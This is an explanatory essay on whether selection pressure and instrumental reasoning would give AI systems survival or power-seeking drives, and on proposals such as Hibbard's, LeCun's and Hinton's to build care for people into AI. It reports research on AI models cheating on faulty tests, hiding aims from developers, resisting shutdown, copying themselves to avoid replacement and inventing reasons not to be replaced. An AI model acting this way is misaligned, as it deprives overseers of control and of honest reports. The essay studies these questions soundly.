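Animals sometimes help one another, mainly when they are related or can expect help in return. Hendrycks doubts that AI systems far more capable than people would help them for either reason. But he doesn't think a bad outcome is inevitable, and he proposes designing agents' motivations carefully, restricting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

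### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI meets the three minimal conditions for it, which dog breeding also meets. But he bases his prediction that AI will be selfish on wild animals, which nobody bred. Selection made dogs gentle because people killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI is domesticated by that definition, since people decide which models to develop and release. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, because an army could select systems for their ability to kill. Selective breeding served earlier as an analogy for how training shapes one network, but here the analogy applies to a whole market.

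No single breeder controls selection in a market, and competing companies can produce a result that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich respond to this concern by pointing to aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades.

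These examples show that competition need not erode safety, but they depend on buyers and regulators being able to recognise danger. Passengers notice crashes, but customers may not notice that an assistant flatters them, or may notice and like it better for that. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when people favour certain animals without meaning to change the breed. That describes much of the AI market better than deliberate breeding does. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and engineers understand so little of how it works. They note that people bred plants successfully for centuries without understanding inheritance, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

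A capable AI might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would need to have selfish aims already, so deception cannot explain where selfishness comes from. That is right as a point about evolution, but training can produce unintended goals without market selection, and selection by visible behaviour would not remove an AI that hid those goals well.

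### What would make AI wild

Animals go feral when they escape human control and choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems could also go feral if they copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied and competed for computing time and money. They agree with Hendrycks that selection would then favour systems that protect themselves and resist shutdown.

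The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026). In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment. According to a press release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, they warn that AI could pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design, so it would not have to wait for useful mutations. They want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares the possible speed of AI evolution to that of bacteria, which can acquire resistance to antibiotics by copying genes from unrelated bacteria.

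Boudry and Friederich doubt that even independent AI systems would undergo blind selection, since intelligent systems could plan their own successors. But every system could plan without any of them controlling the competition, just as companies all plan and the market still produces results that none of them chose.

AI now does a growing share of the research behind new models, which makes their development somewhat less like animal breeding. People still decide which models to release, but the more they base that decision on other AI systems' judgments, the less real control they have over reproduction.

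### Selecting for good test results

In April 2023, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have so many. Several formal models of natural selection acting on AI systems appeared in 2026.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied what happens when developers choose models by their scores on alignment tests. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers. One is its effect on the test score, and the other is its real value to the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. If both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero, and ρ is the correlation between them, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

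1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The deceptive share starts at 25% when test scores are unrelated to real value (ρ = 0), and at about 10% when ρ is 0.8. Models with higher scores are then more likely to be copied into the next generation. When ρ was 0, the deceptive share rose from 25% to about 35%, because selection removed beliefs that scored badly and kept those that scored well, whether or not they were harmful.

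In later simulations, Eicher let beliefs mutate and included a group of harmful beliefs that scored as well on the test, on average, as the beneficial ones. Under strong selection, mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the beliefs' average real value stayed slightly below zero. This result follows largely from the assumption that the test barely distinguished harmful beliefs from beneficial ones.

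Eicher also tried several remedies. Making the test a better guide to real value reduced the deceptive share by about 4 percentage points but lowered scores. Rewriting the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered real value when used alone. Combining both remedies with mutation reduced the deceptive share by about 9 points, raised real value and left scores about the same. Eicher did not test the three parts in pairs, so it is unclear whether all of them are necessary.

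The simulated models do not know about the test or pretend anything, yet selection can still increase misleadingly good behaviour among them. This answers part of Boudry and Friederich's circularity objection, because the models have no selfish aims to hide. The simulation does not estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows ρ for real tests.

### When helping people survives competition

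Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether AI that helps people can survive competition from AI that doesn't. They model lineages, which are groups of AI copies that share weights or a training recipe. A copy can use all its resources to make more copies, or use a fraction of them to provide a service to humans. If everyone benefits from the service, including people who support rival lineages, it gives the helpful lineage no advantage, so people must reward the helpers in particular.

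Let B be the size of the reward, as a fraction of what a copy normally earns. People give it to a helpful copy with probability s, and mistakenly to an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. For each copy that an unrewarded, unhelpful copy would leave, a helpful one leaves 1 − c + sB on average, and an unhelpful one leaves 1 + (1 − s)B. Helping therefore pays when

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

Suppose helping takes 10% of a copy's resources and the reward is worth 15%. If people identify helpful copies correctly 90% of the time, the left side is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, which is more than 0.10, so selection favours lineages that always help. At 80% accuracy the left side is 0.09, and helping uses more resources than it brings in. Lo and Zhao compare the condition to Hamilton's rule, with accuracy playing a role similar to relatedness.

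Some help can survive even without these rewards. Copies in a lineage share weights and equipment, so one fault can disable them all. People may prefer to restore the helpful ones, so helping can insure a lineage against such faults. The fastest-growing lineage helps 20% of the time if a fault occurs in 2% of generations, helping reduces growth by 10%, people never misjudge a copy, and AI cannot restore itself. Selection favours no help at all if people's accuracy in judging copies falls below about 86%, or, however accurate they are, once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

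Punishing unhelpful AI systems favors helpful ones only if the penalty is neither too small nor too large. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces the number of copies an AI leaves by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%, and people misjudge one copy in ten. Real helpers outcompete the rest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an offender's copies. With a 90% penalty, wrongful punishment lowers the helpers' average to 0.82 copies, below the pretenders' 0.85.

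Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions rather than forecasts because the quantities are hard to measure. They also assume that unhelpful AI harms people. For services that customers pay for, the reward for being helpful probably exceeds the cost. That condition is much harder to meet when the AI is considerate towards people who aren't customers, such as the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked.

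*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion paper, examines conflicts between finishing a task and following a rule. It assumes that each generation rewards the same choice in every copy, and that only copies that made that choice leave successors. Suppose pursuing the task is rewarded in 80% of generations and following the rule in the rest. A lineage that always pursues the task dies out the first time the rule is rewarded, on average in the fifth generation. The fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then has only a 68% chance of being rewarded, compared with 80% if it always pursued the task.

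Selection in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks favours agents that always pursue the task, and those agents fail once people also care about conduct. Brennan and colleagues find that an agent can instead learn from experience how often people reward each choice in each situation. They call this socialization when the rewards reflect human judgment. Later training that rewards only finished tasks can undo this learning, though more slowly if the agent remembers a lot of earlier experience. A built-in prohibition resists such training but cannot adapt if it was a mistake.

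The result depends on customers judging all the copies together. If they judged each copy separately, always pursuing the task would be the best strategy in the example. Socialization also teaches an agent to do whatever people actually reward, so if people miss half the violations of a rule and reward the finished work, the fastest-growing lineage will break the rule half the time.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

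These models describe changes over many generations, but behaviour can also spread among agents working on a single task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by making its code return the wrong answer.

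When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note was added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated.

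Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set to cheat in every round, and no submission had a label. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 30% by the last round when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

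The cheating in these networks is an example of imitation rather than natural selection among AI systems. All the agents ran the same model with fixed weights, and cheaters left no more copies of themselves than honest agents did. The agents behaved differently from one another because of what they had read. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Evolution of the cheats themselves can partly explain what happened, in the way that Richard Dawkins described ideas as "memes" that spread from mind to mind. Cheats varied, agents reproduced them, and accepted ones spread more easily. But in one experiment, every cheating agent wrote its own code. In another, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%, with no cheat to copy. Some agents apparently learned only that honest work would fail, and found their own way to cheat.

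Imitation could lead to selection if a company kept the agents whose work passed, or trained its next model on accepted code. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. A company that chose agents by how many tests they passed would have rejected it in favour of models that cheated. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would remove much of the cheaters' advantage.

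## Whether AI systems will have drives to survive and dominate

Suppose an AI agent is copying a company's records to a new server. It reads a message that an administrator will switch it off at midnight, before the job is finished, and it cancels the shutdown. At least three causes could produce this behavior, which looks like a survival instinct.

The agent might have an evolved drive, an aversion to being switched off that became common because systems with it lasted longer or left more copies. Avoiding shutdown might instead be an instrumental subgoal, if the agent's goal is to copy the records and it has worked out that it can't do so once it is off. Or the agent might be following a pattern learned from human writing. People have written a lot about characters who fight for their lives, including fictional computers such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a model trained to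 continue text may act as such a character would.

Researchers cannot tell from one cancelled shutdown which cause was responsible. They could learn more by changing the situation and seeing whether the agent still resists.

| Change to the situation | Evolved drive | Instrumental subgoal | Learned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the agent will finish the job | Still resists | Stops resisting | Resists if the situation still resembles a story about survival |
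| The job can succeed only if the agent goes off | Resists, and the job fails | Accepts the shutdown | Resists if the situation still resembles a story about survival |
| The message gives the same facts in different words | Resists as before | Resists as before | May resist much more or much less |

If an agent values staying on only as a means to finishing a job, whether it will resist shutdown depends on how much staying on improves the chance that the job gets done. Suppose that chance is 90% if the agent stays on and 30% if someone else has to take over. Staying on adds 60 percentage points, so an agent that cares only about the job will cancel the shutdown unless cancelling it would put the job at even greater risk than shutting down. If a second copy is ready and has a 95% chance of finishing, the first copy has no reason to resist.

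The causes can also overlap. A model may learn from human writing how to reason about means and ends, then use that skill to work out subgoals. Training could also strengthen a learned pattern until it no longer depends on the wording of the prompt, at which point it would look much like an evolved drive.

### Machines did not evolve

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that AI systems will have no survival instinct. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and point out that this ability does not supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals the goals of surviving and reproducing. Zador and LeCun also argue that intelligence no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. People tend to assume otherwise because intelligence helped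 individuals among our primate ancestors to dominate others. AI never went through natural selection, so its intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

Zador and LeCun also cite Asian elephants, another intelligent species. Females live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that the pursuit of dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

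Steven Pinker made much the same argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that because natural selection is competitive, humans evolved goals such as beating rivals along with the ability to reason, and that people who fear AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation.

Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic about AI, had already used evolutionary psychology to warn against reading human motives into machines. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) quotes a passage from his 2008 book chapter that describes old science fiction magazine covers showing a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on the viewer's brain. Evolution gave all humans nearly the same emotional machinery, so people can predict one another by imagining themselves in each other's place. This method fails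 for a mind without that machinery. Yudkowsky does not find this reassuring, because a mind that lacks human ambition may also lack human kindness.

Bostrom thinks an AI could be even less like us than an alien. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and offspring, whereas an AI might care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on a beach. He therefore agrees with Zador and LeCun that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a survival instinct, but he disagrees with them about whether an AI needs such an instinct to be dangerous.

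The reassuring argument covers only one of the three causes. Even for that cause, it depends on people controlling which systems get copied, since open competition among AI systems could breed selfish ones. It also depends on developers being able to reliably give an AI the goals they choose. Experiments such as the one in CoinRun, where an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, give reason to doubt that they can.

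### Omohundro's "drives"

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had answered this argument more than a decade before Zador and LeCun made it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a fear of death.

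Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extends the example by arguing that if the robot expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the owner permanently, and its goal of winning at chess gives it no reason to avoid murder. He proposes giving such systems cooperative goals and subjecting them to laws and enforcement, as societies do with human sociopaths.

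Bostrom stated the general idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things, including survival and resources, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent that doesn't value its own existence has a reason to survive if its goal lies in the future. But unlike an animal, a program may be able to copy itself, and then it need not care about any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on. Bostrom therefore considered keeping one's goals more fundamental than staying alive.

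Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These differ from an innate drive such as hunger, which makes people eat even when eating harms every plan they have. A chess robot would try to stay on only as long as staying on helped it play chess. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this reason. He observed that most adults have good reason to file a tax return whatever else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Omohundro blurred the distinction in 2013 by writing that his drives resemble those of humans and animals.

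The word "drive" has misled people on both sides. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* objects that instrumental convergence relies too heavily on comparing AI with living things, but the argument about the chess robot uses no facts about living things. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, cite Omohundro when they warn that survival-oriented AI might abandon its goals. Survival as a subgoal could not cause that, because the agent values it only as a means to its goal.

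The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo makes a related objection in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He holds that a system can care about surviving only if it has something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and fall apart unless the system maintains them. Survival would then be its most basic concern rather than a subgoal, and a robot like that might refuse a mission to Mars as too risky. This is a reasonable account of what an AI would need to have a real survival drive, but an AI could resist being unplugged without one. The chess robot would go to Mars if it expected to win more games there, and it would still resist anyone who tried to unplug it.

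Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* makes a stronger objection. He contrasts the fixed drives of evolved creatures with the narrow, temporary targets of AI systems, which do nothing until someone gives them a task. A chatbot waiting for a question has no future goal that survival would serve. The objection is weaker for agents that work on a single task for hours or days, because they have something to finish.

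### Hinton on subgoals

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, restated the subgoal argument in a September 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes his example of an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Hinton said a moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Even without a malicious user, he said, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". He also expects AI systems to protect their own survival so that they can finish what they were asked to do.

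On this account, a safe system must care about what people meant as well as understand it. Hinton said that present systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal they are given, and that people might be safer if the systems mainly cared about human well-being. He therefore favours building care for people into AI.

Hinton has not always distinguished subgoals from instincts. Quanta Magazine quotes him as saying of chatbots, "They want to survive like we do", after he described one that had copied itself to avoid replacement. The magazine reports that in a test of this kind, the researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. Copying itself was a fairly obvious way to follow those instructions, so it is weak evidence that the chatbot wanted to live.

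The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the magazine that the subgoal argument rests on a mistaken view of intelligence. Someone who goes to fetch you a coffee, she said, doesn't first gather all the world's resources to make sure nothing can stop them. She is right that a small errand gives an agent little reason to do anything drastic. But it does give the agent a reason to stay on until the coffee arrives, so the dispute is about how far an agent would go to avoid being stopped.

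### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of AI risk often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents will therefore pursue it, and the third is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to defend the third claim, and he thinks that nobody has.

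He supports this partly by pointing to the moral understanding of language models. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. Such an answer is weak evidence of what a model would do. In the July 2026 hacking incident and its reconstructions, Claude Mythos 5 usually said an attack would be harmful when researchers asked it directly, but attacked anyway.

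His criticism of the mathematical arguments is more persuasive. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain class of models, most possible reward functions favour keeping options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. In a toy version of the argument, an agent must settle permanently in one of four states, one of which is being off. If every ranking of the states is equally likely, being off has a one in four chance of coming first. With 100 states, the chance is one in 100.

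Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If there are 97 of these and three other states, the same counting implies that 97% of rankings favour Dreamland, so developers could make an AI safe by offering it enough dream states. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do. Thorstad adds that many rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour robbing an old woman over helping her cross the road, but this doesn't show that decent people are decent by luck.

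In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an AI would probably do if its desires were random. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices for later. He finds no general tendency to survive or acquire resources, because random desires can as easily favour the consequences of being off as those of staying on. An agent that only wants to bring you milk as soon as possible would also be foolish to gather resources first.

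*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) answers Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. If one choice leaves open everything that another does and more, an agent that picks the best available plan can never do worse by taking it, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney shows that power is a convergent goal under several precise definitions. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't say which choice gives it more power, so we can't predict what it will choose. The exception is an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power, since being able to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal. The claim that power is a convergent goal is therefore of little help in predicting what ordinary agents will do, but of more help with the agents that would be most dangerous.

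Tarsney says it is unclear whether reliable alignment will be difficult, and does not claim that power-seeking AI will be hard to prevent. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still count instrumental convergence among their reasons for doubting that alignment will save humanity.

Training does not pick goals at random, which weakens any forecast based on what most possible goals would favour. But companies train agents to complete long tasks, and staying on helps with nearly all of them. So there is a case for expecting some resistance to shutdown even without the theorems, but it depends on whether training also makes agents care enough about their operators' decisions to accept leaving a job unfinished.

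A separate criticism concerns Bostrom's claim that agents will protect their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require this, because an agent that gives up a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue over two days but will lose that desire overnight unless she presses a button. On their view, it is not irrational for her to ignore the button, because by the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic replied that deciding not to press it is irrational, because when she decides, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that her decision will prevent that.

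The critic is right about any agent that judges the future by its present goals. In an online discussion of the paper, Southan accepted that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons and said the paper was not a prediction of what AI systems will do.

### Survival-like behaviour in language models

Some models have resisted being switched off in shutdown experiments. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) attributes this resistance to the pursuit of goals rather than to instinct. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that the evidence cannot yet distinguish instrumental reasoning from simpler behaviour that the scenarios provoke.

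Masumori and Ikegami put language-model agents in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that compete for food. Agents lost energy with each step and died when they ran out. The researchers told the agents that they could share energy or kill other agents to take theirs, but did not tell them to survive.

In one test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model.

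The researchers then added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. One Gemini model stopped attacking, and the other attacked as often as before. Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's change may reflect a genuine survival instinct, presumably because dying in a game doesn't matter. But the rules and energy levels were the same in both versions, so the change fits a pattern learned from text at least as well, since text about games describes different behaviour from text about starvation.

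In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a poisonous area, and the instructions warned that anyone who stepped in it would soon die. Four of the eight models obeyed in only a third of trials, although three of those four always obeyed when the path was safe. The refusals could reflect fear, but an agent that cared only about the treasure might also have refused if it expected to die before reaching it. GPT-4.1, which always obeyed, made less than half as much progress on the poisonous route as on the safe one. A better test would guarantee that the agent could deliver the treasure before dying. The poison should then deter an agent with a survival drive but not one that only wanted the treasure.

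Masumori and Ikegami's explanation is that evolution shaped how people reason about survival, and that models learn this reasoning from human writing, which is full of it. If so, Zador and LeCun were right that AI did not evolve, but it still learned evolved ways of reasoning from people's writing.

Training on suitable text can make a model argue for its own continuation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on answers that defend their continued operation. In one example, the assistant is asked whether it is alive and says that it isn't alive biologically, but that replacing it would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. After this training, the models also argued for their own continuation in new conversations. Answers that gave the assistant a personal stake had a stronger effect than those that mentioned only the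 practical losses.

A role-reversal test in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to separating the causes. A model recommends whether a newer system should replace one already in use, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of the proposed replacement, with the same facts each time. Some models recommended keeping the old system when they played it and replacing it when they played the new one. They invented drawbacks to switching in the first role and dismissed them in the second. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2% better.

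An agent that cared only about the work would choose the better system in either role, so survival as a subgoal does not easily explain these reversals. A survival drive would, and so would a pattern learned from people who defend their jobs.

*SurvAIval* (2026) compares models' behaviour with the private reasoning they wrote before acting. When this reasoning considered the model's own survival and did not reject it as a reason, 59% to 73% of episodes showed self-preservation, depending on the model. When the reasoning did reject it, 14% to 20% did. The open model gpt-oss-120b showed self-preservation in 79 episodes. In 35 of them its reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but it told the human so in only 17.

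By contrast, in 47 of its 67 episodes with self-preservation, Kimi K3 was mostly concerned about the users who depended on it. That makes its self-preservation look more like a subgoal, although a model can also learn from human writing to give unselfish reasons for staying in place. Researchers could tell Kimi K3 that another system will look after the users and check whether it still resists.

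## Proposals to build care for humans into AI

If an AI agent will resist shutdown whenever staying on serves its goal, developers might try to make people's welfare part of that goal. Several researchers have proposed this, usually with a parent's care for a child as the model.

### Hibbard's machines that love people

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made an early proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He rejected the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's idea of giving robots laws against harming people, arguing that laws are ambiguous and that a super-intelligent machine could search them for loopholes like a lawyer. Any learner needs values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others, as hunger and pain do in animals. Hibbard wanted a machine's basic value to be love, meaning a wish for people to be happy and prosper.

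Developers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result of this training into a more intelligent machine as its innate values. That machine would get positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not. It would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat its predictions as rewards.

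Hibbard foresaw some of the dangers, including that a machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die. If three people rate their happiness at 9, 9 and 3, the average rises from 7 to 9 if the third dies. His model was therefore "the love of a mother for her children", because a mother values each child and puts her effort where it is needed. He also thought machines should have no interests of their own, since people would not be able to tell how such interests affected a mind they could not understand.

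In a draft chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with these values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a person, and no person would mistake those pictures for happy people. He added that Yudkowsky had ignored his revised design from 2004, in which the machine keeps learning what humans and their happiness look like, and its judgments are reinforced when the people it currently recognises agree with them.

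Yudkowsky answered that labelled examples cannot determine what counts as a smile. Suppose developers label pictures of smiles as positive and pictures of frowns, cats and boats as negative. A rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits these labels as well as a rule that excludes them, much as "reach something red" fitted every training maze. People exclude the molecular faces because they know what they want the machine to do, and the pictures don't contain that information. The 2004 revision has a similar weakness, because a powerful machine could manufacture things that resemble people agreeing.

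A small error in the recogniser could lead the machine to make molecular pictures of smiles instead of making people smile. Suppose the recogniser gives a real smile a score of 1 and a molecular picture of one a score of 0.001, and the machine tries to maximise the total. Eight billion smiling people would score 8 billion, but ten trillion pictures would score 10 billion.

Yudkowsky also imagined a recogniser that never made a mistake about smiles. A weak machine using it would seem to work, because it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could fix people's faces in permanent smiles. This case is harder for Hibbard to answer because better recognition doesn't help. The machine may know that a forced smile is not happiness and still pursue whatever its reward responds to, as people do with artificial sweeteners.

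In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard argues that the designer of an ethical AI must choose its utility function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome, and take responsibility for it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the environment determines the rewards and the designer builds an agent to earn them.

### Evolving human values, or copying how people acquire them

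Since evolution has produced creatures with human values at least once, developers might try to evolve AI systems that share those values. Bostrom considered this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and gave two reasons against it. First, an evolutionary search may find a system that meets the stated criterion but doesn't do what its designers intended. A criterion that captured everything they valued would avoid this, but they could write one only if they had already solved the problem. Second, the search might create and discard huge numbers of minds capable of suffering, as natural selection has done.

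Bostrom then asked whether an AI could acquire values as people do. Human genes don't contain the concepts of a person or of well-being, but they build a brain that forms these concepts from experience and some mechanism that attaches value to them rather than to, say, flowerpots. Imprinting in birds such as ducks and geese is a simple case. A newly hatched chick comes to want to stay near a suitable moving object that it sees in its first day, usually its mother. The chick inherits this tendency but learns from experience which object to stay near.

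He thought it would be hard to copy the human mechanism, which evolution took a very long time to produce and probably fitted closely to the human brain. An exact copy might also be undesirable, because people can be very cruel. Developers might do better with an artificial mechanism that produced kinder values than most people have, but it would have to differ from human nature in exactly the right ways.

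The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought Bostrom exaggerated the difficulty. *Superintelligence 20*, a set of notes for an online reading group, quotes his reply that an AI able to manipulate people must already understand what they consider moral. Developers could then name some admirable people, all dead so that the AI could not influence them, and tell it not to do anything most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

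*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that language models absorb human values along with knowledge because they learn from human writing, so the main task is to make them apply the ethical values they have already learned. The attacks by Mythos 5 showed that this is still a substantial task.

### LeCun's hardwired objectives

LeCun had dismissed the fear that AI would have a survival instinct, but he wanted to give it drives. In a 2022 paper he described an agent with a fixed module called the intrinsic cost. The module assigns a cost to the present state of the world or to a future state the agent predicts, and the agent tries to keep that cost low over the long run. *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* reproduces his list of drives that developers could hard-wire into the module. A legged robot might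 feel good when it stands up, has a full energy supply or meets a new situation. It might also feel good when it perceives joy in people nearby, which LeCun hoped would motivate empathy.

This last drive closely resembles Hibbard's proposal. An agent could satisfy the drive by helping people, but also by drugging them or avoiding anyone sad.

In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) called for systems that can reason and plan but remain "steerable and safe". Such an agent would check its plans against its objectives each time it acted. Its good behaviour would therefore depend less on habits carrying over from training and more on whether it predicted the results of its plans correctly and whether its cost module scored those results as people would.

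### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known proposal of this kind in August 2025 at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. He wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts" because he doubted that people could stay in charge by force. He said that smart AI agents would soon develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. According to *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026), he compared the way a superintelligence could manage people to an adult controlling a three-year-old with sweets.

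Hinton's main reason for wanting AI to act like a mother, quoted in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025), was that a mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. A mother could ignore her baby's crying, he said, but her biology and social pressure make her respond. He said of AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He preferred AI mothers to AI assistants because people can fire an assistant but not their mother.

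A superintelligence might be able to remove its own maternal instinct, but Hinton expected that most superintelligences would keep it because they would not want people to die. Similarly, few parents would take a pill that ended their love for their child. Hinton's reasoning is a hopeful use of Bostrom's argument that agents will protect their goals.

The argument explains why care might last once an AI has it, but not how to produce it. It applies equally to a faulty version of care, so an AI that cared about smiles instead of happiness would also resist correction. If most but not all caring systems kept their instinct, someone would still have to restrain the rest.

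In an earlier post quoted by Futurism, LeCun pointed out that political, business and military leaders often direct people smarter than themselves. He predicted that AI assistants would have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". But leaders can dismiss their staff and rely on laws and institutions, whereas the baby in Hinton's example can do neither. Hinton's example is therefore closer to the situation he fears, in which people can no longer enforce their wishes.

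A baby has only limited control over its mother, though. It can get her to feed it, but she decides what it eats, and she stops a toddler from touching a hot stove however loudly the child protests. If AI systems treated people the same way, people might be safe but have little say in what happened to them.

### What the proposal leaves open

According to zhangxinyue (2025), Hinton admitted that the technical details were unclear and urged researchers to start work on them. He has not said whether the instinct would come from a reward function, training examples or a fixed part of the system. He also has not said whom the AI should treat as its children, what it should do when they disagree, or how developers could distinguish care from behaviour that merely earns approval.

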